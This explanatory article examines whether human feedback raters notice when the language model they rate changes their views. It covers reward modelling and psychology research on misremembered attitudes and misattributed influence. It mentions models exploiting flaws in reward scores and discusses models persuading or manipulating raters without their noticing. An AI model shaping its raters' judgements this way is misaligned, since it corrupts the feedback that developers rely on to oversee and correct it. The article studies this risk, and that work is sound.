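# Can human feedback raters tell when the model they are rating has changed their views?

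## How human ratings train a model, and what it means to notice a change of view

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers pay raters, also called annotators, to read pairs of answers and pick the better one. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted scores. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and developers now use it alongside several other kinds of training.

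Raters learn from what they read and sometimes change their minds. A person who spends weeks comparing a model's answers about housing policy may finish with different views on housing and judge the later answers by those views. If raters notice the change, a developer can ask them about it and adjust for it. Otherwise, the developer will treat the altered judgements as independent opinions about the model, even though the model helped to produce them. Psychologists have studied since the early 1970s how well people recognise changes in their own opinions, and this work is directly relevant to what raters can be expected to report.

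### From a pair of answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, illustrates the process with a pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

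By this stage developers have usually taught the model to follow instructions by training it on example answers. They then ask people to compare answers, because choosing the better of two is much easier than writing an ideal one. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes rating scales with five or eight points, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, though developers often reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

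The next step is to fit the reward model. This is typically a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with picks they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

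The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the probability that a rater picks A is about 0.73. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is about 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because only the difference counts. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's pick. In the first example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

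In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model departs from its starting version, since a model trained hard against an imperfect score tends to exploit its flaws. No rater needs to read these answers, because the reward model uses raters' earlier choices to estimate how people would have judged them.

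Developers prefer to have raters compare answers written by the model in training or a closely related one, so raters often read a lot of text from the model their choices will change. The data tend to arrive in batches. According to Lambert, a typical contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and some developers have gone through many rounds of collection and retraining. This could create a feedback loop, in which raters are influenced by a model that their earlier ratings helped train. It is not publicly known how much of the feedback used to train the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI models. Lambert writes that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

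### What developers take for granted about the rater

Raters can only form an opinion of two answers by reading them, but they need a standard to judge them by beforehand, which includes their beliefs about the topic. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry model in the ordinary way assume that raters already have this standard rather than forming it from the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) expresses this assumption formally as a fixed probability, for a given prompt, that one answer beats another. Each pick is a noisy sample of that probability, and with enough picks the noise averages out.

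In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) break the assumption into three parts: each person has a preference about the response, the rating task captures it, and combining many raters recovers the true signal when they disagree. They accept that this works fairly well where one answer is plainly better, as in the South African example. It works less well for questions about harm, tone or politics, where people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, they found that one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in about a fifth of pairs.

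Raters can be inconsistent in this way without having been influenced. The person who rated a greeting 10, 50 and 100 in different sittings was probably not persuaded of anything between them. If such inconsistencies are random, they add noise, which more data will reduce. Ghafouri and his co-authors argue that they are not entirely random, because in a second dataset the less consistent raters also judged content less harmful. A change that pushes many raters the same way is a different problem, as the arithmetic below shows.

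Suppose that raters with their original views put answer B half a point above answer A, so 38% of them pick A, and that reading the model's output changes some raters' views enough to reverse the gap, so 62% of those affected pick A. If 60% of the picks come from affected raters, A wins about 52% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward model ranks A above B. Collecting ten times as much data would only estimate the 52% more precisely. Discarding raters who disagree with the majority would not help either, because raters whose views have moved in the same direction agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive this result for raters whose judgement changes under stress or distressing material. They offer it as a hypothesis to test and have no measurements of how often it happens. The same algebra applies to raters whom the model has persuaded.

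Other researchers have objected to the assumption of fixed preferences on broader grounds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls it reasonable only when people deal with an AI system over fairly short periods. Lambert lists as an open question how repetitive labelling changes what a rater prefers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes the full assumption as being that preferences are "stable, reportable, and aggregable". The issue here is whether they are reportable, since a developer could correct for unstable preferences if raters could report the instability.

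A change in a rater's picks does not prove that the rater's views have changed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid, where each move lost a point, each coin earned one and reaching the goal earned fifty. Without changing the scoring, the researchers could change which routes people preferred by training them to compare routes in a particular way and, in some settings, just by rewording the question. A rater's picks can therefore drift because the instructions changed or because the rater now interprets them differently, even if the rater's beliefs about the subject are the same.

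### Measuring a shift

A shift here means the view a person holds after exposure to a model minus the view the same person would have held without it. Graham and Coppock (2021) define attitude change the same way in *Asking About Attitude Change*. They use Y(1) for the attitude someone would express after receiving some information and Y(0) for the attitude they would express without it, so the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, because a rater who has read the model's answers can no longer be asked for their view as someone who hasn't.

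The definition compares a rater's current views with those they would hold now without the model's influence, rather than with their past views, because opinions also change through news, conversation and second thoughts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) similarly measures influence against how a person's preferences would have evolved had the AI system done nothing.

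There are two usable substitutes for the missing quantity, Y(0). One is to ask raters for their views before they see any answers. This gives a figure for each person, but it is accurate only if nothing else changed their views in the meantime. The other is to randomly assign people to read the model's answers or not, then compare the groups' average views. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so outside events affect both equally and cancel out when the groups are compared. However, this method doesn't give a figure for any one rater. If the exposed group averages 6.1 on some scale and the control group 5.2, the average shift is 0.9, but everyone could have moved by 0.9, or a fifth of them by 4.5 and the rest not at all. Asking both groups for their views beforehand combines the advantages of the two methods, though detecting a smaller shift still requires more raters.

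The choice of control condition also matters. Control raters might read nothing, read a more balanced model's answers, or work on an unrelated topic, and each comparison isolates a different influence.

Asking raters afterwards whether, how far or why their views changed yields a self-report. This cannot replace either measurement, because raters have to reconstruct Y(0) from memory or imagination, and it is unclear whether they can do that accurately. They may also answer a different question. Graham and Coppock found that survey respondents who were asked how something had changed their attitude often stated their attitude instead.

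### What a rater might notice

A rater who spends a month comparing a model's answers on rent policy might notice that the answers favour rent control. Noticing this requires no self-knowledge, because it is an observation about the text. The rater can spot the slant, feel forewarned, and still change their own view because of it.

The rater might also notice that their own view of rent control has changed. To do so, they need some memory of their earlier view to compare with their current one. Noticing how far their view has moved requires a more accurate memory. A rater may be right that they have become more favorable to rent control but badly wrong about whether they were first opposed to it or only doubtful.

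Finally, the rater might notice what changed their view. Even a rater who perfectly remembers going from firm opposition to mild support still has to work out whether the cause was the model's arguments, its confident wording, a news story or their own reflection. Crediting the wrong cause is misattributed influence.

A rater whose views the model has changed may not notice the change, or may notice it but wrongly credit their own reasoning. These two failures need different checks. A rater who has not noticed will say "no" when a developer asks whether their views have changed, and a record of the earlier view is enough to expose the error. A rater who credits their own reasoning will correctly say "yes", and the developer may then see no cause for concern. Only a comparison with people who did not read the model's answers can show that the rater is wrong about the cause. Both failures can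 also occur when the model's output is meant to help the rater, as with AI-written critiques or staged debates between models.

The extent of noticing can be put as a number. Take a scale from 1, complete disbelief in a statement, to 9, complete belief. Before reading any answers the rater marks 3. Afterwards the rater marks 7 and, when asked to recall the first mark, says 6. If nothing else intervened, the shift is 7 − 3 = 4 points. The rater's own account implies a move of 7 − 6 = 1 point. The noticed share is the acknowledged part divided by the whole:

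noticed share = (final view − recalled initial view) / (final view − initial view) = 1/4

A rater with perfect recall would score 1, and a rater who believed they had always held their current views would score 0. The score can exceed 1 if a rater exaggerates how much they have changed. It becomes erratic when the actual shift is close to zero, and it doesn't show what caused the shift.

The example resembles a real experiment in Wolfe and Williams (2018), *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*. They asked American students how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and some weeks later gave many of them a text arguing against their position. On a scale where low numbers mean a firmly held view, those students averaged 2.23 at the start and 4.02 after reading, and they recalled their starting point as 3.58. They acknowledged 0.44 of a 1.79-point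 move, or about a quarter. Attributing the whole move to the text probably overstates its effect a little, because students who read a text supporting their own position also drifted 0.42 points towards the middle. The group average can also hide differences between students. It would show a quarter if every student recalled a quarter of the change, or if one in four recalled all of it and the rest none.

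Wolfe and Williams asked people to recall their earlier belief instead of asking the simpler question "did your belief change?", because people can answer that question correctly only if they remember what they believed before. Asking for recall also leaves less room for people to describe themselves as open-minded or steadfast.

None of these measures shows whether a shift was bad. A rater who thought Jacob Zuma was still president and learned otherwise from GPT-4's answer has shifted, and their later ratings will be better for it. Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing people may be the main purpose of a teaching or therapy system. The usual distinction is between manipulation and rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately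 subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to identify it in practice.

Noticing a change of view is not a reliable test of whether the rater learned something or was manipulated. People absorb correct facts and forget that they ever believed otherwise, and a rater can know that a model's flattery won them over and keep the opinion anyway. To tell learning from manipulation, someone has to examine whether what the model wrote gave the rater good reason to change their mind.

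## Recalling an earlier opinion after it has changed

Around 1970, psychologists asked the same recall question that Wolfe and Williams later put to their students. The psychologists were trying to settle a dispute about why people change their minds after arguing against their own views.

In the standard experiment, a researcher asks students to write an essay opposing something they believe and then measures their attitude. Students who had no choice about writing it, or who were paid well for it, usually keep their view. Those who think they freely agreed tend to move towards the essay's position. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel discomfort when they have argued for something they reject without a good excuse, and that they ease it by rejecting the position less. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds instead that people partly work out their own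 attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they have just done and the circumstances. An onlooker who sees a student freely write against student control of the curriculum will conclude that the student opposes it, and the student will conclude the same, without necessarily drawing on the earlier attitude.

### Essays and discussions

Bem and McConnell (1970), in *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena*, reasoned that if the earlier attitude mattered to this process, students should be able to recall it afterwards. They first measured students' attitudes to the essay topic. A week later the students wrote essays against their own position, some by choice and some under instruction. One group then stated their current attitude, while another tried to recall the attitude they had given the week before. Because the groups were separate, no one answering the recall question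 had just written down a current opinion they could repeat.

Students who had chosen to write the essay moved towards the position they had argued for. Those asked to recall their earlier attitude placed it about where the others' attitudes now stood. If the two groups are comparable, the noticed share of the change is close to zero, and the students apparently believed they had not changed their minds. A week's forgetting does not explain this, because control students had no difficulty recalling their earlier opinions, according to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how well people can report on their own thinking.

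Raters usually meet someone else's arguments rather than write essays against their own views, so their situation is closer to that of the students in Goethals and Reckman (1973), *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*. As Nisbett and Wilson describe the experiment, high school students first gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including bussing to racially integrate schools. One to two weeks later, the researchers invited them to discuss bussing in groups of four. Three members of each group had the same opinion. The fourth, a student working for the researchers, came prepared with persuasive points and argued steadily for the other side.

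The arguments made students who had opposed bussing much more moderate and turned most of those who had supported it against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answer, and reminded them that it would be checked against the record. Control students recalled theirs accurately. The original opponents remembered being much more favourable to bussing than they had been. The original supporters remembered, on average, being against it, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered being.

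The researchers also watched the discussions and talked to the students afterwards. Some students had started nodding along with the planted arguments. Most later said that the discussion had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought, and none said that it had changed their position. They remembered the discussion and could say what they had got out of it, but they hadn't noticed their opinions changing, so they had no reason to ask what had caused the change. A rater who missed a change in the same way might truthfully tell a developer that the model's answers were informative and had supported their own opinion.

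### Changing a belief by reading

Both of those experiments had a social element, since the students had either committed themselves on paper or sat in a room with a persuasive classmate. The participants in Wolfe and Williams's two experiments only read a text, so these experiments are the early evidence closest to what raters do.

The topic was spanking, because most undergraduates have no children and know little of the research, so their views were likely to be loosely held. The first experiment had 128 students, who had all given a firm answer at the start of term, from 1 to 3 or from 7 to 9 on the nine-point scale. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, they read about 1,900 words arguing either that spanking works or that it doesn't. The instructions said that the text covered only one side. After a break and some comprehension tests, the students marked their current belief. The experimenter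 took that sheet away and gave them another, on which they had to circle the number they had chosen at the start of term. The second experiment had 117 students and a gap of 6 to 10 weeks. This time students read on paper, studying the text as they would for an exam, and could underline and take notes.

The averages below are on a scale where low numbers mean a firmly held view, whichever side the student was on.

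| | Start of term | After reading | Recalled start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

As calculated above, readers of the opposing text in the first experiment noticed a quarter of the change in their opinions. The share was almost the same in the second experiment, at 0.44 of 1.74 points.

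That figure is probably a little too low, because some of the move was not persuasion. When researchers select people for extreme answers, they pick up some who happened to answer more extremely than usual that day. These people will tend to give milder answers the next time, whatever they read in between. This is called regression to the mean, and there is nothing in it for anyone to notice. Readers of the supporting text went through the same selection, so their drift gives a rough estimate of it. In the first experiment they drifted 0.42 points and acknowledged none of it. Subtracting their figures from those of the other group gives

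noticed share = (0.44 − 0) / (1.79 − 0.42) = 0.44 / 1.37 ≈ 0.32

In the second experiment, the supporting group drifted 0.32 points and recalled a starting point slightly milder than their current view, so their acknowledged change was −0.10. The same subtraction gives (0.44 + 0.10) / (1.74 − 0.32) = 0.54 / 1.42 = 0.38. The correction is imperfect because the supporting text may have pushed readers back towards their original view and hidden some of the drift. But on either calculation, students missed most of the change.

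Comparing the two groups' memories is more informative than any of these fractions. In the first experiment, the students assigned to the two texts started with nearly the same opinions, 2.06 and 2.23. After reading, one group remembered starting at 2.48 and the other at 3.58, so the text a student received had changed their memory of what they believed two months earlier.

Wolfe and Williams also report that the text affected recall almost entirely through its effect on belief, so students whose beliefs moved further made larger errors. Some of this link may come from the arithmetic, because they calculated both the change in belief and the error in recall as differences from the same initial rating. If a student carelessly circled 1 instead of 3 at the start of term, both numbers go up.

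Students who seemed to have read more carefully, because they were better at recognising sentences from the text or could list more of its evidence, were no better at recalling their earlier belief. With around 60 readers per group, the experiments could have missed a modest benefit, but a developer should not assume that careful raters will recall their earlier views accurately. All the students had stated their current belief just before the recall question, which could have steered their answers, but varying the order in a follow-up study made no difference.

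### Why memory follows the current view

The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Michael Ross, who proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct their past attitudes instead of retrieving them from memory. They start from what they think now, which they can easily tell, and then apply an assumption, usually unspoken, about whether their attitudes of this sort tend to stay the same or change. If they assume that an attitude has stayed the same, they conclude that they have always thought what they think now. In Ross's interpretation of the bussing experiment, the students assumed their opinions were stable, so the more the discussion changed their opinions, the less accurately they remembered their earlier ones. Wolfe and Williams cite similar errors in people's memories of their political opinions and of how happy they had been with someone they were dating.

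If the theory is right, it changes what a noticed share means. A person who reconstructs the past in this way recalls their current view minus however much they assume they have changed. The acknowledged change is then simply the assumed change, and

noticed share = assumed change / actual change

A rater whose opinion has moved four points on a nine-point scale could estimate that change without remembering their earlier opinion. If they assume no change, the share of the change they report is 0. If they assume one point, it is 0.25, and if they believe the job has transformed their thinking and assume six points, it is 1.5. A rater who happened to assume four points would score a perfect 1.

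Wolfe and Williams consider another explanation, that people rely on what comes to mind most easily. Someone who has just read 1,900 words on spanking can easily recall those arguments. The basis for their earlier answer, perhaps a childhood experience or a vague feeling, is much harder to retrieve, and they may have made up that answer on the spot when surveyed. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not distinguish between them. Students who acknowledged a quarter or a third of the change may have partly remembered their earlier opinion, or they may have assumed that reading about a subject usually changes people's views a bit.

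The best way to improve raters' reports would depend on why they misremember their earlier opinions. If they assume their views are stable, telling them that people often change their minds should make them report more change. But raters whose views had not changed would also report more change, so the average might become more accurate while individual reports did not. If raters have trouble remembering the old view, it would make more sense to have them write down their opinion and reasons at the start, so that they have something definite to remember.

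Recall experiments never settled the original dispute between dissonance and self-perception theories. Greenwald (1975) argued in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* that such experiments could not settle it, because supporters of either theory could explain any result by reinterpreting the conditions. Bem and McConnell had themselves called the choice between the theories a matter of "loyalty or aesthetics". The experiments still show errors in recall, whichever theory one prefers.

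Woodyard's *Self-perception, dissonance, and premanipulation attitudes* mentions an exception to those errors. In a modified replication of Bem and McConnell by Woodyard and Chris, students with extreme views on an issue that was important to them recalled those views accurately after writing the essay. Extremity alone can't explain their accuracy, because every student in Wolfe and Williams had given an extreme answer and they still misremembered. Personal importance is a more likely explanation. Woodyard's own experiment also suggests that the earlier attitude still influences the new one. Students strongly in favour of abolishing university fees moved from 1.25 to 2.95 on a nine-point scale after writing essays for keeping them, while students who had been neutral from the start and wrote the same essay finished at 4.95.

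If people remember their earlier opinions better on topics that are important to them, a doctor rating medical answers may remember fairly well what they used to think about a treatment they prescribe every week. When rating answers about rent control, the same doctor would be more likely to misremember their earlier opinion, like the students who read about spanking.

### From weeks to hours

People in these experiments had to remember an opinion they had held one to eleven weeks earlier. A rating session lasts hours, so it is reasonable to expect raters to remember their earlier opinions better than these participants did, but none of the experiments tested a gap that short.

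A short gap may not solve the problem, though. The control students in the two older experiments recalled their opinions accurately after a week or two, so time alone caused little error. The errors appeared in people whose opinions had changed. The noticed share was also no higher where the gap was shorter. It was around zero after one week in Bem and McConnell, and between a quarter and a third after about two months in the spanking experiments. Those studies differed in too many other ways for this comparison to show that time is irrelevant, but it gives no sign that recent opinions are easy to recall once they have changed.

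The gap between a rater's earlier and current opinions may be weeks rather than hours. Rating contracts can run for six weeks, and a model's influence might build up a little each day. A rater who compares today's opinion with yesterday's would then find hardly any difference on any day. To see the whole change, they would have to remember what they thought in the first week, and the students failed at the same task. This is an inference, since the experiments all changed people's minds in a single sitting.

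Students in the experiments also had an advantage over most raters because they had stated their opinion on a numbered scale. Someone might remember circling a 3 even after forgetting the belief behind it. A rater who starts by choosing between two answers about rent control has never said what they think of it, so they have no number to remember.

The more promising difference is that developers keep a written record of raters' choices to train the reward model, so they can find out what a rater chose in the first week without relying on anyone's memory. Someone has to look at the record or show it to the rater, because knowing that it exists is not enough. The bussing students knew that the researchers had their original answers and would check, and they still misremembered. The record of choices also shows only which answers a rater preferred, not what they believed about the subject,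 so the developer also needs the opinions that raters gave before they read any answers.

Showing people their old opinion corrects their memory of it, but does not necessarily bring the opinion back. Greenwald describes two experiments from the early 1970s in which students wrote essays against their own views on student control of the curriculum. Snyder and Ebbesen had some students spend a few minutes organising their thoughts on the issue before writing, and the results fitted the prediction that these students would change less. Ross and Shulman reminded some students, after the essay, of the attitude they had stated a week earlier, and those students changed more. The methods differ in other ways too, so timing may not be the whole explanation. But a developer would be unwise to assume that raters who see their first-week answers will go back to judging as they did then. They may accept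 that they gave the old answer and still prefer the new one.

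## Naming what changed a judgement and by how much

A record of their earlier opinions can show raters that they have changed their minds, but they may still be wrong about why they changed or how much of the change was due to the model. Psychologists have tested how well people identify the causes of their own judgements, and survey researchers have tested how well people estimate how much something influenced them.

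### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson discussed the essay and bussing experiments in arguing more broadly that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this view, people explain a judgement by thinking of what would normally cause one like it. An outsider could do the same, although it may feel like looking inward to the person doing it.

Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment in a shop, where they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. Unlike knit, weave or sheerness, position does not seem like a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings. When the interviewers asked directly whether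 it could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, and most seemed to find the question strange.

These shoppers had made their choice seconds earlier and knew what it was, so they had nothing to remember. They were wrong only about what had influenced it, whereas the bussing students failed to notice any change.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which people tried to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, the experimenter, Maier, casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some of them a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found did not help people solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that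 the swinging cord had helped.

People can reverse cause and effect when they explain their judgements. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent and behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their feelings about the teacher had affected these ratings, and those who saw the cold version said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. A rater could similarly judge a friendly model's facts more generously because of its tone, then report that they liked the answer because it was accurate.

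People also report influences that did not occur. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then name, among other things, a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Almost no one mentioned the pairs when explaining an answer, and they said things like "My mother uses Tide". When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. The researchers compared these reports with the number of students the pairs had actually influenced:

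awareness ratio = students reporting an influence / students influenced

They estimated how many students a word pair had influenced by comparing the students' answers with those of students who had not learned it. If 20 out of 100 students say "Tide" after learning "ocean-moon", and 10 out of 100 say it without learning the pair, the pair accounts for about 10 of the 20 answers. Across the eight expected answers, the number of students who reported the influence ranged from 0 to 244% of the number estimated to have been influenced.

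In another experiment, students rated a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one. A noisy saw is a plausible reason for disliking a film. Similarly, a rater who has read that AI is persuasive might find it plausible that a model had influenced them, and report that it had when it had not.

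If people infer causes in this way, an outsider who knows only the general situation should be as accurate as the person who made the judgement. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having female participants read a woman's long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details: her looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then reported how each detail had affected each judgement. Outsiders who had not read the application predicted the effects from one-line descriptions.

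For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' predictions did slightly better, at 0.98. Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Some effects on these judgements were harder to guess. For instance, people tend to rate a stranger more favourably if they expect to meet them.

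### What people do know about their choices

Critics have questioned both the experiments and the conclusion. The stocking result may not show a failure of self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suspected that shoppers worked from left to right and put off choosing until they had seen more. In a 2014 review of claims about unconscious influences on decisions, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that shoppers may compare each pair with the best so far and end up preferring the last one. If so, they were choosing on apparent quality and were right to deny that position was their reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection can be expected to reveal.

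This is a good defence of the shoppers, but it doesn't make their answers more useful to someone who wants to know what affected the choice. A developer who asks raters whether the order of two answers affected their picks is asking about a cause, whether or not the raters would call it a reason. Nearly all the shoppers answered that kind of question wrongly.

Other critics have suggested that participants said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) concludes that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up once this possibility is taken into account. This possibility is a serious problem for the power-saw experiment. The experimenter apologised for the noise before asking whether it had affected the ratings, so some students may have said yes out of politeness. Nisbett and Wilson conceded this kind of problem, and also accepted that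 shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, had stated their position in a way no evidence could refute, and had used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-application experiment and found clear evidence that readers had access to what had influenced them. The original correlations are weak evidence against such access, because each rests on only five details. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual test of significance, so a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with either good self-knowledge or none.

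Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers fitted statistical models to each person's choices to estimate the weight given to each attribute, then compared these estimates with the weights the person reported. The correlation for each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 in one with films. Asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

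Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants choosing homes used a single attribute and only had to say which one. Excluding everyone who used a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their method, such as whether they had weighed everything or taken a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% described it correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

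Morris and his co-authors then repeated the comparison with outsiders. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and was paid more for estimating that person's weights more accurately. The participants still did better, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that outsiders should do just as well, at least for choices of this kind.

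Results for school choice were less encouraging. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* examines how well parents know what drives their choice of school. In 16% of its tasks, parents would have chosen differently if they had followed their stated weights. The weights revealed by their choices had an average correlation of only 0.39 with a separate measure of what they considered important. This correlation is not directly comparable with those for homes and films, because it was calculated across parents for one attribute at a time, whereas Morris and colleagues calculated theirs across attributes within each person. But the result is a reason not to assume that people can report what drives every choice as well as they can for renting a home.

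The older and newer findings can both be right, because they concern different kinds of influence. The people choosing homes saw the nine attributes on every trial and then reported on those same attributes. The experimenters had also told them at the start to notice how they chose. They didn't have to detect an influence missing from the list, such as an option's position on the screen, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had deliberately looked for influences that people would fail to spot.

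Raters may therefore be able to say quite accurately that they care more about correct facts than a pleasant tone. But if weeks of reading a model's answers have led a rater to value confident wording, the rater could accurately report how much weight they now give it without knowing that the model had changed that weight. Morris and his co-authors measured the weights people used and did not ask where those weights came from. Accurate reports would help a developer understand a rater's current standards, but would not show whether the model had shaped them.

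### Stating an opinion instead of a change

Even if raters correctly identify the model as a cause, a developer also needs to know how much it changed their views. The developer could ask raters whether the model's answers made them more or less favourable to something, but pollsters often ask this kind of question and can get bizarre results.

Before Alabama's special Senate election in 2017, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether allegations that Roy Moore, the Republican candidate, had committed sexual misconduct against four underage women made them more or less likely to support him. Of these voters, 38% said less likely, 33% said the allegations made no difference and 29% said more likely. Taken literally, these answers mean that nearly three in ten voters preferred Moore because of the allegations.

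Graham and Coppock think these voters were saying they supported Moore anyway. Survey researchers call it response substitution when people answer a question they would like to answer instead of the one they were asked.

To test this explanation, Graham and Coppock gave people information on a range of political topics and asked a random subset to state their current opinion before saying how it had changed. If people were using the question about change to express their opinion, those who had already stated it should be less likely to report a change, and they were. Asking for the opinion first lowered the share reporting any change by 13.5 percentage points among Democrats and 7.9 among Republicans, according to the paper's *Errata*, which recalculates the figures. Among independents, who may have had less of an allegiance to express, the share fell by only 2.2 points, too little to distinguish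 from chance.

In the data behind the correction, two groups of Republicans read the same list of provisions in the 2017 tax law. In one group, 70% said that the information made them more supportive of the law. In the other, whose members had first been able to state their support, only 30% said so. The groups were small, at 37 and 47 people, but the difference is large.

### Imagining the opinion without the information

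Graham and Coppock call the usual wording the change format. They propose replacing it with a counterfactual format, which splits the task in two. People first state their current opinion, and then say what they would have answered if they hadn't known the information. The researcher does the subtraction:

self-reported effect = Y(1) − Ỹ(0)

As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are the person's opinions with and without the information, and Ỹ(0) is their guess at Y(0). Subtracting the true effect, Y(1) − Y(0), gives

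error in the self-report = Y(0) − Ỹ(0)

The size of the error in the self-report therefore equals the size of the error in the guess. A person who assumes that they would always have held their current opinion will guess Ỹ(0) = Y(1) and report no effect, however large the real effect is. The format removes the temptation to express an opinion through the wrong question, but it does not improve people's memory or imagination.

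Graham and Coppock checked both formats against randomised experiments. In one, participants read about Tony Cornish, a former Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom few people elsewhere had heard of. Some also read that a Democratic colleague had accused him of sexual harassment. Participants rated their support for him from 1 to 7, and comparing the groups showed how much the allegation actually affected it.

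| | Answers in the change format | Effect from the counterfactual format | Effect in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% less likely to support him | −0.49 | +0.02 |
| Republicans | 57% no change, 24% less likely | −1.07 | −2.01 |

Cornish lost about two points among Republicans and almost nothing among Democrats, who were unlikely to vote for him anyway. In the change format, however, Democrats appeared to have turned against him, while most Republicans seemed unaffected. Answers in the counterfactual format correctly showed a larger change among Republicans, but Democrats still reported about half a point of change that the experiment did not find, and Republicans reported only about half of the real change.

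Across ten topics and two parties, the change format gave the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 out of 20 cases, and the counterfactual format in 3. Some of these mistakes matter little, because many of the real effects were close to zero and their direction was partly chance. Still, tossing a coin would be wrong about 10 times in 20, so the change format did no better than guessing on this measure. The original paper said that in all three of the counterfactual format's errors, neither estimate could be distinguished from zero, but the *Errata* corrects this to two. The exception is the Democrats' view of Cornish, where people confidently reported an effect that the experiment did not find.

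The comparison may make the counterfactual format look slightly more accurate than it is, because people's first answers go into both its estimate and the experimental one. Its estimates of the size of effects were also often wrong, differing from the experimental estimates by more than chance would explain in 6 of 20 cases. The other 14 may also be inaccurate, because eight of the ten topics came from a survey of only 417 people, split between the formats and parties, which could easily have missed moderate errors.

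### Two tests involving Donald Trump

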